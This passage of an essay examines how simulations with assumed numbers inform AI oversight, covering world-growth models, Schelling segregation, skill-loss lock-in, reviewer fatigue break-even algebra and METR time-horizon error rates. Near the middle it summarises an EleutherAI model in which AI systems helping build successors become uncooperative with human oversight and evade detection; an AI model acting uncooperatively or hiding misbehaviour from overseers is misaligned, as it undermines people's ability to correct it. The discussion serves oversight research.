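Disputes over assumed equations predate AI. In *World Dynamics* (1971), Jay Forrester of MIT presented a computer model of the world's economy and environment, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) developed it further. In the later book's main scenario, population and industry grow until they overshoot the planet's limits and then collapse.

The economist William Nordhaus criticized Forrester's model in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), writing that Forrester had taken none of its 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships from data or empirical studies. He also rebuilt the model and, as he recalls in Conversable Economist's *Nordhaus Reflects on Technology and Climate Change* (2024), found its results highly sensitive to many assumptions.

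In one test, Nordhaus plotted birth rates in several countries against national income, next to Forrester's assumption about how population growth responds to rising living standards, and the two looked quite different. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that this was the wrong comparison because the curve showed the effect of living standards with food, crowding and pollution held constant, while in the real data all of these change together. Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), in which the chemist Ugo Bardi takes Forrester's side, reports that the full model produced birth rates qualitatively consistent with the historical record. Forrester's objection was sound, but rough agreement with one historical pattern is a weak test of a model with so many adjustable relationships, and it doesn't show that the model is right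 about a collapse that hasn't happened.

The 1992 sequel to *The Limits to Growth* reported that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most common outcome in thousands of runs over the years. Nordhaus returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), which explained why those runs were weaker evidence than they seemed. The modellers had doubled the stock of natural resources, doubled farm output and removed the limits on pollution. But they had left out continuing technological progress and allowed little substitution of plentiful inputs for scarce ones, so changing the quantities could delay the collapse but not prevent it.

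Nordhaus showed this with a model small enough to solve by hand. Without technological progress, income per person must fall, because a growing population shares a fixed amount of land and uses up its resources. Different values for population growth or resource use change only the speed of the fall. With technological progress, income per person rises if

yearly progress > (1 − labour share − capital share) × population growth + resource share × depletion rate.

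The shares measure how strongly output depends on each input. Nordhaus used 0.6 for labour, 0.2 for capital and 0.1 for resources, with population growth of 1% a year and depletion of 0.5% a year. The threshold is then 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.25% a year. Progress in developed countries had historically been 1% to 2% a year.

As in the argument about α, an omitted term reverses the result once it passes a threshold. Nordhaus could compare the threshold with historical measurements, whereas Di Santi and Florida had none for α. The historical measurements still didn't settle the matter, because the small model also assumes that capital and labour can replace scarce resources without limit. Nordhaus acknowledged that decline would still follow if they couldn't and technology didn't make up for it, and concluded that the debate was "ultimately an empirical matter".

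Others also tried changing the structure of the world model. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, discussed two modified versions and judged that the model's makers had generally overstated its suitability for guiding policy. *Understanding World Models* recommends building simple, transparent models to check parts of a complex one. A modeller who wrote down the two-term average above would have known the sign of the result before running the 2,640 combinations.

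### Schelling's segregation model

Thomas Schelling showed in the 1970s that a city can become sharply segregated even if nobody wants it to. In his model, people of two groups move whenever fewer than half their neighbours belong to their own group, and are equally content with any other neighbourhood. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, asked whether the result depended on this threshold. They simulated a city of 250,000 homes, 15% of them empty, with equal numbers of black and white residents, and measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete separation.

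Segregation was high under Schelling's threshold rule. When Bruch and Mare instead let a neighbourhood's appeal rise smoothly with the share of residents from a person's own group, the segregation index levelled off at about 0.1. They used Detroit surveys to check which rule was more realistic. In 1976, 71% of white respondents said they would move to an area that was 7% black, 50% to one that was 21% black, 26% to one that was 36% black and 16% to one that was 57% black. This gradual decline suggested a smooth response, so Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain the high segregation of American cities.

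The paper tried another equation and used data to choose between the two, which is what critics of simulations usually ask for. It won three prizes from sociologists, but its main result was wrong.

van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, wrote the model again from scratch, twice, with different programmers and programming languages. Both versions disagreed with the published results. Much depended on a parameter, β, that sets how strongly people's preferences guide their moves compared with chance. At β = 0 they move at random, and at very high values they always choose the neighbourhood they like best. Bruch and Mare had reported the smooth rule in detail only at β = 1. At that value even people with a threshold are quite erratic, and if half the empty homes are in areas they dislike, they choose one of those 27% of the time. When van de Rijt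 and colleagues raised β to 55, the smooth rule produced more segregation than Schelling's threshold.

They confirmed this with a city of just two neighbourhoods. If m is the share of one group living in the first neighbourhood, and the other group mirrors it, the share after the next round of moves is

e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1 − m))).

An even split, m = 0.5, always reproduces itself, but each round multiplies any small imbalance by β/2. If β is below 2, the imbalance shrinks and the city integrates. If β is above 2, the imbalance grows, and at β = 3 the city settles with 93% of each group in its own neighbourhood.

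Bruch and Mare had tried values of β from 5 to 55 and reported that all of them gave low segregation, like that at β = 1. In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), they acknowledged that an error in their code had produced those results. The sweep was not an independent check on the finding because every run used the same faulty program. With the error corrected, the preferences in the Detroit surveys led to high segregation.

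They maintained that the form of the rule still matters, and their corrected results support a more limited version of that claim. Below a β of about 5, the threshold rule produces more segregation than the smooth rule. Above it, both produce a lot, but the smooth rule does so faster. Part of the disagreement arose because van de Rijt and colleagues stopped their runs after a million steps, before the threshold model had reached a similar level of segregation.

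The survey data mattered most for a different feature of people's preferences, which is how sharply their satisfaction peaks at the mix they like best. Most black respondents in Detroit liked mixed neighbourhoods and were fairly indifferent about the exact mix, with at least 85% willing to live in any neighbourhood between 29% and 86% white. When Bruch and Mare gave these preferences to everyone in the corrected simulation, the index of dissimilarity was only about 0.1, whereas it was very high when everyone had the white respondents' preferences. Van de Rijt and colleagues had found that people who want diversity can still end up segregated, but they had assumed that satisfaction peaks sharply at an even split, so that a single arrival can upset a balanced neighbourhood. The surveys show a much flatter peak, which neither Schelling's threshold nor a straight line would have suggested.

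## What a simulation with assumed numbers can show

Schelling didn't use measured data in his model, but it still disproved the common belief that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice, because one counterexample was enough. Simulations of human oversight can be useful in similar ways. They can reveal consequences that the modeller hadn't noticed, and they can identify which number a decision depends on, even if nobody has measured it yet.

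### Simulation as inference

*Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) distinguishes learning about the world by observing it from learning by drawing conclusions from what one already knows. A simulation does only the second. Researchers often call a simulation run an experiment because they don't know the outcome beforehand and it may surprise them, but Beisbart and Norton point out that the same reasoning would make working out the square root of 234,398 an experiment.

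Beisbart and Norton's paper deals with Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, as the program with 200 answers a day did to determine whether each answer was wrong. A modeller learns nothing about the source of these numbers, and can take them from a Geiger counter, a roulette wheel or a formula and get practically the same result. Beisbart and Norton illustrate this by estimating π/4, which is about 0.7854, as the average of a function over random numbers. With 10,000 numbers, they get 0.7851 from one starting point and 0.7875 from another.

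Each run of a simulation of reviewers is a long chain of simple calculations. By the law of large numbers, the mean of many runs is probably close to the value that the assumptions imply. Anything we can learn about real reviewers from the output must therefore have been in the assumptions.

A simulation with assumed numbers can still be useful, because people don't see everything that follows from what they assume. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, finds it implausible that anyone who knows the premises of an argument thereby knows its conclusion. In an extreme example from mathematics, Thomas Hales used a computer to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems in his proof of a conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and still couldn't confirm all of it.

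Parker uses a stricter definition of new knowledge. Someone who knows their height (1.8 metres), their weight (75.5 kilograms) and the formula for body mass index gains no "genuinely new" knowledge by calculating that theirs is 23.3. The same would apply to a modeller who calculates what follows from facts they already know, though a colleague who didn't know those facts could learn something genuinely new from the result. In practice the label matters little, because people who could calculate their body mass index often haven't done so.

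*Why computer simulations are not inferences* disputes the comparison with arguments. It grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but holds that scientists use them and learn from them differently. It calls them "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. On this view, the modeller of an oversight simulation needs evidence that real reviewers behave like the simulated ones. If the simulation is instead an argument, the modeller still needs evidence for its premises.

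### Four purposes of a model

How much evidence a model needs depends on its purpose. *Different Modelling Purposes* (Edmonds and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes seven purposes, four of which matter most here.

| Purpose | What the modeller claims | What the claim needs | Example from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model reliably anticipates data that the modeller doesn't yet know | Repeated success on such data, to a useful accuracy | How many minutes an AI tool will save in a hospital that hasn't installed it |
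| Explanation | These mechanisms could have produced what people observed | Plausible mechanisms, a fit to several observed patterns, and checks that the fit doesn't need very special settings | Fatigue as the cause of a rise in missed errors |
| Theoretical exposition | This set of rules generally behaves in this way | Checked code, a thorough search of the settings, and serious attempts to refute the claim | When a population that relies on AI can return to working without it |
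| Illustration | Something is possible, or an idea works like this | One clear example | More review making a system less safe |

A modeller with no data about the world can still do theoretical exposition or illustration well. Problems arise when someone uses a model for a purpose without justifying it for that purpose. Edmonds and colleagues give *The Limits to Growth* as an example. They regard its model as an illustration of how delayed feedback can lead to collapse, but many readers took it for a prediction. The book warned against reading its graphs as exact predictions, but described the model as developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers.

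Modellers can mislead themselves too, because after enough time with a model they may start to assume the world works the same way. Turan's inverted U illustrates well how extra review could backfire, though the paper's title claims more than that.

### Why a population may not go back

The models by Lambiotte and by Frigerio and colleagues are theoretical, and their results are much less obvious than their assumptions. Both assume that people who rely on AI lose the skill to work without it. Lambiotte and, independently, Frigerio's team derived from this that a population can get stuck relying on AI even when everyone would earn more as an unaided expert.

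In Lambiotte's model, someone who works without AI earns an amount equal to their skill, which lies between 0 and 1. Someone who works with AI earns a fixed amount, b. Working without AI moves skill towards 1, and working with AI moves it towards 0. From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy that colleague's way of working. The more the colleague earns relative to them, the more likely they are to copy. They see what the colleague earns, but not what they would earn after switching.

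Suppose b is 0.6. In a population of experts who each earn 1, a person who tries AI earns 0.6, so few others copy them and AI use dies out. If everyone already uses AI and has lost their skill, they all earn 0.6. A person who then gives up AI earns almost nothing at first, and will usually go back to it before recovering enough skill for others to copy them. Both situations are stable even though AI is equally useful in each, and the population's history determines which one it is in.

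For people who quit AI to bring the others back, each must on average win over more than one other person before returning to AI, much as an infection spreads only if each case causes more than one new case. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when quitters' average skill during the time they hold out is greater than b. That average depends on ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch between working with and without AI. If earnings have only a weak influence on whom people copy, quitters succeed when b is below

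θ* = ρ / (1 + ρ).

Both states are stable when b is between θ* and 1, and when b is above 1, even experts adopt AI. For ρ = 0.4, this formula gives a θ* of 0.29. Lambiotte uses a stronger influence of earnings, which raises θ* to 0.32. With these values and b = 0.6, Lambiotte's equations imply that quitters have an average skill of about 0.26 and each win over about 0.57 people, so the return fails.

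In these calculations people lose and relearn skills at the same speed. When Lambiotte separated the two speeds, the threshold for return depended only on how fast people relearn, because once everyone has lost their skill, it no longer matters how quickly they lost it. The speed of loss has its effect earlier, on how easily a population tips into dependence. With b at 0.6 and skills adjusted to people's habits, the tipping point was 71% adoption when skills eroded slowly, 59% when they eroded twice as fast and 48% when they eroded four times as fast.

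A temporary increase in AI's advantage can make simulated people permanently reliant on it. Lambiotte temporarily raised that advantage, b, from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. In these runs, people also occasionally switched at random. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and skills take about five weeks to adapt, a 15-week boost left no lasting dependence, but after a boost of 17 weeks or more, every simulated population kept relying on AI. When skills were lost a quarter as fast, the boost had to last about 37 weeks to create lasting dependence.

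Frigerio and colleagues add a force that works against dependence, which they call crowding. As more people use AI, their work becomes more alike and loses value. If an unaided expert earns 1, two stable states can exist when

(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m,

where η is the lowest level to which skill falls under constant AI use, c is how much AI-assisted work loses in value when everyone uses AI, and m is the rate at which people switch at random.

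The left side measures how strongly AI use reinforces itself. The 8 comes from the case where half the population uses AI and adoption rises slightly. Imitation amplifies the rise at a quarter of the rate on the left, because it requires one user and one non-user to meet (½ × ½), and random switching shrinks it at a rate of 2m. The rise keeps growing if a quarter of the left side exceeds 2m, which is the same as the left side exceeding 8m.

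With c = 0.25, m = 0.002, η = 0 and ρ = 1, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.016, so two stable states are possible. In this case, they occur when AI-assisted work, before crowding, is worth between 0.79 and 0.96 times as much as an expert's unaided work. Two stable states become impossible if ρ exceeds about 2.8, or if people who constantly use AI keep at least 47% of their full skill.

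The model also implies something few people would guess, that making the output of AI systems more varied makes dependence harder to undo, because it reduces crowding. When Frigerio and colleagues lowered c from 0.25 to 0.10, the value of AI below which a dependent population returns to independence fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The value above which an independent population adopts AI fell only from 0.96 to 0.95.

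### What would have to be measured

Lambiotte says the conclusions rest on "no calibration against data", and Frigerio and colleagues call their model "deliberately minimal". Neither paper can show whether any real profession has two stable states, but both give conditions that someone could check.

The most basic quantity to measure is b, the value of AI-assisted work compared with an expert's unaided work on the same task. It will differ between tasks. Frigerio and colleagues cite blind comparisons in which AI scored higher than people on closed, structured tasks and lower on open-ended ones. In Lambiotte's model without crowding, once b exceeds 1, the only stable state left is the one in which everyone uses AI.

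To estimate ρ, Frigerio and colleagues suggest combining two measurements:

ρ = ln 2 × (persistence of people's choices / half-life of an unused skill).

Persistence is roughly how long a person's current choice predicts their later ones. If an unused skill has a half-life of eight weeks and choices persist for four weeks, ρ is about 0.35. If choices persist for a year, ρ is about 4.5. With the values of c, m and η above, lock-in is possible when choices persist for four weeks. It is not possible when they persist for a year, because people who give up AI stay away from it long enough to regain the skill.

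This formula assumes that people relearn a skill as quickly as they lose it. If they don't, measuring how fast people forget gives the wrong number for the question of return, because Lambiotte's threshold depends on how fast they relearn. Researchers would have to measure how fast people who have lost a skill regain it when they practise again.

Crowding needs a different interpretation in oversight. For writers, c is the penalty for sounding like everyone else. Code reviewers could face a similar penalty if they all used the same AI tool and missed the same errors, but its value should not be carried over from creative work.

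Frigerio and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require ρ. If skills follow their equation and the population has settled, the difference in average unaided skill between people who work without AI and people who use it should equal

variance of skill / [(1 − η) × x × (1 − x)],

where x is the share of people who use AI. If half of them do, the variance is 0.04 and η is 0, the difference should be 0.16. A survey that found a difference of 0.02 would count against the equation, or against the assumption that the population had settled.

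Two of the assumptions are structural, so measuring the parameters wouldn't fix them. Both models assume that people choose how to work by copying successful colleagues, but in many workplaces a manager decides. They also assume that AI-assisted work is worth the same whoever does it, but in oversight a skilled reviewer should catch errors that an unskilled one misses. Lambiotte tested what happens if the user's skill adds to the value of AI-assisted work. The range of b with two stable states was 0.24 wide when skill added nothing, 0.14 when a fifth of the user's skill counted, and 0.05 when two fifths did. This effect of skill resembles the α that Di Santi and Florida had left at zero, and the same experiment, comparing people alone, the AI alone and both together, would help to estimate the effect.

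### When models agree

Lambiotte tried other rules for how people copy each other and still found two stable states. When people copied only colleagues who earned more, the range of b was 0.20 wide instead of 0.24. Checking whether the same result follows from different assumptions is called **robustness analysis**. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) quotes the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He meant that every model simplifies in some false way, but a result that many models share probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

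Philosophers disagree about how much such agreement proves. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that relying on it means confirming a claim without any observations, and that this works only in unusual circumstances. If all the models imply the same result and at least one of them must be true, the result is true, but modellers can rarely be sure that any of their models is true. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006) defends the practice against this criticism. *Buyer beware* (Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, 2011) argues that its power "has been greatly exaggerated" and that it is better for discovering things than for confirming them.

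Some defenders compare models that agree to witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. The story is probably true, because the witnesses would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Harris argues that this defence fails because results from models in the same family aren't independent in the way it requires. A reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts the criticism but points out that agreement can still raise confidence a little. To reach high confidence, a modeller would have to show that the result doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions.

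The population models of Frigerio and colleagues and of Lambiotte use different formulas for copying, so their agreement makes it less likely that lock-in is an artefact of one formula. But both models assume that AI use erodes skill, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. Suppose someone gives the assumption a 50% chance of being true, and lock-in a 60% chance of following if it is. The probability of lock-in by this route is then 30%. A second model with a different copying rule might raise the 60% figure to 80%, and the overall probability to 40%. However many such models agree, the overall probability can't exceed 50% until someone collects data on skill loss.

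### A break-even value

A modeller who doesn't know a parameter's value can instead ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. The **break-even value** is the value at which a different policy becomes the best one in the model.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when fresh, and this rate falls by s for every 100 items reviewed. The day's queue has 200 items in random order. A program has ranked them by risk, and the riskiest 100 contain 90% of the errors. The employer can have the reviewer check all 200 items or only those 100.

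If the reviewer checks all 200, the average detection rate is the rate halfway through, after 100 items, so the share of errors caught is

0.8 − s.

If the reviewer checks only the riskiest 100, the average is the rate after 50 items, and 90% of the errors are in the queue:

0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5s) = 0.72 − 0.45s.

The two policies tie when 0.8 − s = 0.72 − 0.45s, which gives s = 0.08 / 0.55, or about 0.145.

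| Loss per 100 items (s) | Errors caught, all 200 checked | Errors caught, riskiest 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 70% | 67.5% |
| 0.145 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 58.5% |

Checking everything catches more errors if the reviewer loses less than 14.5 percentage points per 100 items, and checking the riskiest half catches more if the loss is greater. An employer can't learn the actual loss from the model, but can use the model to decide what to measure and roughly how precisely. An employer who learns that the loss is between 2 and 8 points doesn't need a better estimate. If it is between 12 and 17 points, the better policy remains unclear, but the two differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, so choosing the wrong one would matter little. The break-even value of 14.5 points is also a natural starting point for deciding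 how large a study has to be.

The algebra suggests better policies too. Suppose the reviewer still checks all 200 items but takes the riskiest 100 first. The share of errors caught is then

0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5s) + 0.1 × (0.8 − 1.5s) = 0.8 − 0.6s.

Checking the riskiest 100 items first and then the rest catches more errors than checking only those 100, as long as the tired reviewer still catches anything, because the extra items can't tire the reviewer before the important ones. At s = 0.145, it catches 71% of errors instead of 65.5%. A break after 100 items that fully restored the reviewer's attention would have a similar effect. The dilemma between full and partial review therefore depends on the queue's order and the lack of a break as well as on fatigue.

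This result didn't require measuring s, but it leaves out the reviewer's time and the sound items they wrongly reject. It also wouldn't help someone who must approve a coding agent's actions as they come in, because they can't sort actions that haven't happened yet.

Larger models can have several break-even values. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published a model of whether AI systems that help to build their successors will mostly cooperate with human oversight. Under its central settings, about 25% of this AI labour ends up uncooperative, which is above the danger line that the group set, somewhat arbitrarily, at 10%. The share drops just below that line if cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones half as often as assumed, if uncooperative systems are about 30% worse than cooperative ones at spreading their traits, or if people detect and correct misbehaviour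 three to six times as effectively.

EleutherAI presents the model mainly as a way to find such critical uncertainties, and recommends measurements to reduce them, such as retesting old AI systems with newer methods to see how much misbehaviour earlier tests missed. This is a sensible use of uncertain numbers. The group also concludes from the model that the world is investing far too little in safety. That may be right, but it is much less secure, because plausible changes to the same numbers would bring the share below the danger line.

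### Reporting assumed numbers

Readers can judge a simulation only if they know which of its numbers came from data. The simplest way to tell them is a table that lists where each parameter came from and how it affects the conclusion. For the break-even example, the table could look like this:

| Parameter | Value | Origin | Effect on the break-even value (14.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per day | 200 | Assumed | Falls to 7.3 points with 400 items, if the choice is still between all and the riskiest half |
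| Detection rate when fresh | 80% | Assumed | Falls to 10.9 points if the rate is 60% |
| Share of errors in the riskiest half | 90% | Assumed | Rises to 26.7 points if the share is 80%, falls to 7.6 points if it is 95% |
| Loss per 100 items | 0 to 30 points | Varied | This is the number to compare with the break-even value |
| Order of the queue | Random | Assumed | With the riskiest items first, full review always catches more |
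| Recovery during the day | None | Assumed | With full recovery after 100 items, full review always catches more |

In a real study, some entries under "Origin" would be "measured" or "borrowed", with the source listed. The table also shows that the employer needs to know how well the program ranks the items, because a small change in ranking quality changes the break-even value a lot.

For the rest of the model, many authors follow the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol, a standard format for describing agent-based models that Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006 and updated in 2010. An ODD description begins with the model's purpose, the simulated actors and their properties, and the order in which things happen. It then covers the ideas behind the design, the starting conditions, any outside data the program reads in, and the full rules. The table of origins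 belongs with the rules. Edmonds and colleagues noted that the protocol had no set categories for the purpose, so authors often described the purpose too vaguely for readers to know how to judge the model. Naming one of the purposes that Edmonds and colleagues distinguish would solve this.

Many people will read only the conclusion, so its wording matters most. The example doesn't support the claim that checking only the riskiest items catches more errors, because that depends on how real reviewers behave. It does support the statement "Checking only the riskiest half catches more errors if reviewers lose more than 14.5 percentage points per 100 items, the queue is in random order and they take no breaks." If the other values in the table hold, that statement is true whatever real reviewers are like. It would be clumsy as a title, but the abstract should give at least the fatigue condition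 next to the result.

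## Measuring how often the AI is wrong

Most of the measurements missing from these simulations concern people. The AI's performance is easier to measure because testers can quickly run a model on thousands of tasks, and fatigue doesn't affect its results. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. But a benchmark score isn't the error rate that a reviewer will face, and estimating that rate from the score requires several assumptions.

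### What a simulation needs to know about the AI

A single error rate, like the 5% in the example with 200 answers a day, can hide large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI failed 21% of checks on training runs and 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A reviewer who got equal numbers of both would see an error rate of 48%, which is far from the rate for either task. A simulation therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of task, and for easy and hard tasks within each kind.

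A simulation also needs data on how severe the errors are. Many benchmarks record only a pass or a fail, so a badly formatted report and a deleted database can count the same until an expert grades the failures by the harm they would cause.

Errors also differ in how visible they are. Suppose that 90% of an AI's errors make a program crash, and reviewers catch 95% of those, while the other 10% are subtle and reviewers catch only 20%. The overall detection rate is 87.5%, but 64% of the errors that reviewers miss are subtle. If a new version of the AI makes half as many crashing errors and just as many subtle ones, the detection rate falls to 81%, even though the reviewers are just as good at catching each kind. A detection rate therefore depends on both the reviewers and the AI, so a modeller can't assume that a rate measured with one AI holds for another.

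The last input is whether the AI signals doubt. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the AI marks 20 answers as uncertain, including 6 of the wrong ones. Then 30% of the marked answers are wrong but only 5% of the rest, so a reviewer can spend more time on each marked answer. Testers can measure this by asking the model for its confidence in each benchmark answer.

### From a time horizon to an error rate

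METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the AI will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

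A modeller who wants the error rate on 8-hour tasks needs a formula that connects the two lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If t is the length of the task and T the time horizon, the chance of success is

0.5^(t/T).

For t = 8 and T = 27, this gives 81%, which corresponds to a 2.5% chance of failure for each hour of human working time. When T doubles to 54, it gives 90%. If the trend continues, the share of errors in the reviewer's queue would fall from 19% now to 10% in three or four months.

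Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares this to radioactive decay and gives a rationale for it: a task may consist of many steps, each of which could end the attempt. The constant rate is still an assumption, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave it up in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula,

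0.5^((t/T)^k),

in which k = 1 means a constant rate and a lower k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model and usually close to 0.6. With k = 0.6, success on the 8-hour task is 72% instead of 81%, and one doubling later it is 80% instead of 90%.

| Length of task | Error rate if k = 1 | Error rate if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.6% | 4.1% |
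| 1 hour | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 28% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 75% | 65% |

The choice of formula matters most for short tasks. A simulation of someone reviewing 15-minute tasks would contain about six times as many errors with one formula as with the other, even though both use the same time horizon.

METR fits a third formula, a logistic curve. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) notes that for OpenAI's GPT-5 this curve gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A constant rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, and k = 0.6 would put it at 21. Comparing these figures isn't an independent test, because METR read both horizons off its fitted curve. A logistic curve as steep as GPT-5's, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, gives a 73% success rate on the 8-hour task, almost the same as k = 0.6. But Ord reports that the flexible formula gives a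 task length for 99% success that is one-twentieth of METR's, and that the data don't show which is right. A modeller whose simulation depends on rare failures in short tasks needs many more results on such tasks, which a better formula won't replace.

An agent's failure rate can fall over time even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Suppose it has a 10% chance of failing each hour on half of its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. The average rate is 5.5% in the first hour but only 2.2% after 20 hours, because most of the attempts that haven't failed by then are on the easier tasks. In that case, the modeller should give the two kinds of task separate error rates instead of looking for a better curve.

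Human working time may also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Within that range, an average error rate for each kind of task may work better in a simulation than any of these formulas.

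The horizon is also uncertain because METR has to estimate how long people take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27 hours were off by up to that much, the true figure would be between 12 and 62 hours, and success on the 8-hour task (with k = 0.6) would be between 58% and 82%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

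### From the benchmark to the workplace

With a 27-hour horizon and k = 0.6, an AI should succeed at 83% of 3-hour tasks and 75% of 6-hour tasks. Agents at OpenAI did far worse. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

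The comparison isn't exact, because the models may differ and OpenAI counted only tasks that an agent finished without anyone stepping in. But other comparisons also show a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths at 80% success and found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A modeller who took an error rate straight from the benchmark would probably give the simulated reviewers too few errors to catch.

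Part of the gap arises because test designers prefer tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's original tasks all came from software engineering or research, as its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. METR has since added tasks that call for judgment. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks with less easily checked answers may not have seen the same speedup. Applying the 3.6-month doubling time to a simulation of doctors reviewing AI-written letters would therefore be a guess.

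Employees also learn which tasks the AI is good at and hand over more of them, which lowers the error rate even if the AI stays the same. The Rundown AI points out that better delegation could explain some of the improvement at OpenAI. To separate the effect of better delegation from that of a better model, a company could give the old and new models the same random sample of its tasks.

Automatic scoring adds to the gap because it misses defects that a reviewer would care about. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, runs tests to see whether an AI's change to a program works. But *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people responsible for the programs, rejected half of the changes that passed, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If an AI passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would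 reject half of those changes, the share of unacceptable work is 60%, not 20%. Maintainers also reject some good work, so a fair estimate would need their rejection rate for changes written by experienced colleagues.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work at the research institute Epoch AI instead of relying on automatic scoring. None met the institute's standard for employees, although two had the highest scores on its own index of AI capabilities. For a simulation, a few dozen tasks from the workplace being simulated, graded by the people who normally review them, could be more useful than thousands of benchmark results.

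### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

Even if the error rates of the AI and the reviewer were measured perfectly, they wouldn't show how often both are wrong on the same items. Suppose an AI and a person separately do the same 1,000 tasks, and each gets 200 wrong. In each cell of the table, the first number applies if their errors are unrelated, and the number in brackets applies if they tend to fail at the same tasks. All the numbers are invented.

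| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 640 (720) | 160 (80) |
| **AI wrong** | 160 (80) | 40 (120) |

Suppose also that the person, when reviewing the AI's work, catches an error exactly when they would have done that task correctly themselves. If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the person catches 160 of the AI's 200 errors and misses 40. If their errors overlap, the person catches 80 and misses 120, three times as many, even though both error rates are still 20%. With unrelated errors, the AI would have to be wrong 60% of the time for the person to miss 120. The two error rates alone barely limit how many errors the person misses, since the number of shared errors could be anything from 0 to 200.

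AI and human errors overlap partly because long tasks are hard for both. Ord gives a k of about 0.37 for people in METR's data, compared with 0.6 for AI. If both had a 27-hour horizon, the AI would get 9% of 1-hour tasks wrong and people 19%, and both would get half of the 27-hour tasks wrong. With equal numbers of each task, the AI's average error rate would be 30% and people's 34%. A modeller who used only these averages and treated the errors as unrelated would expect people to catch 66% of the AI's errors. If the errors are unrelated only within each task length, people would catch 55%, because most of the AI's errors are on the 27-hour tasks, which people also find harder.

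Shared misconceptions would lower the figure further, and a modeller can find them only by comparing answers item by item. They may not show up in a benchmark score, because the AI gets credit for a wrong answer if the person who wrote the answer key made the same mistake.

METR's records could supply a table like this for software tasks, because people and AI systems attempted the same ones. As ErnestScribbler explains, METR estimates human working time from successful attempts only, but a table of shared errors would need the failed ones too. The table would show who can do a task, which isn't the same as who can review it. A reviewer may recognise a good solution they couldn't have written, or accept a persuasive error they would never have made alone. The assumption behind the 160 and the 80 therefore needs a separate test in which reviewers see the AI's answers.

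### Contests between weaker overseers and stronger systems

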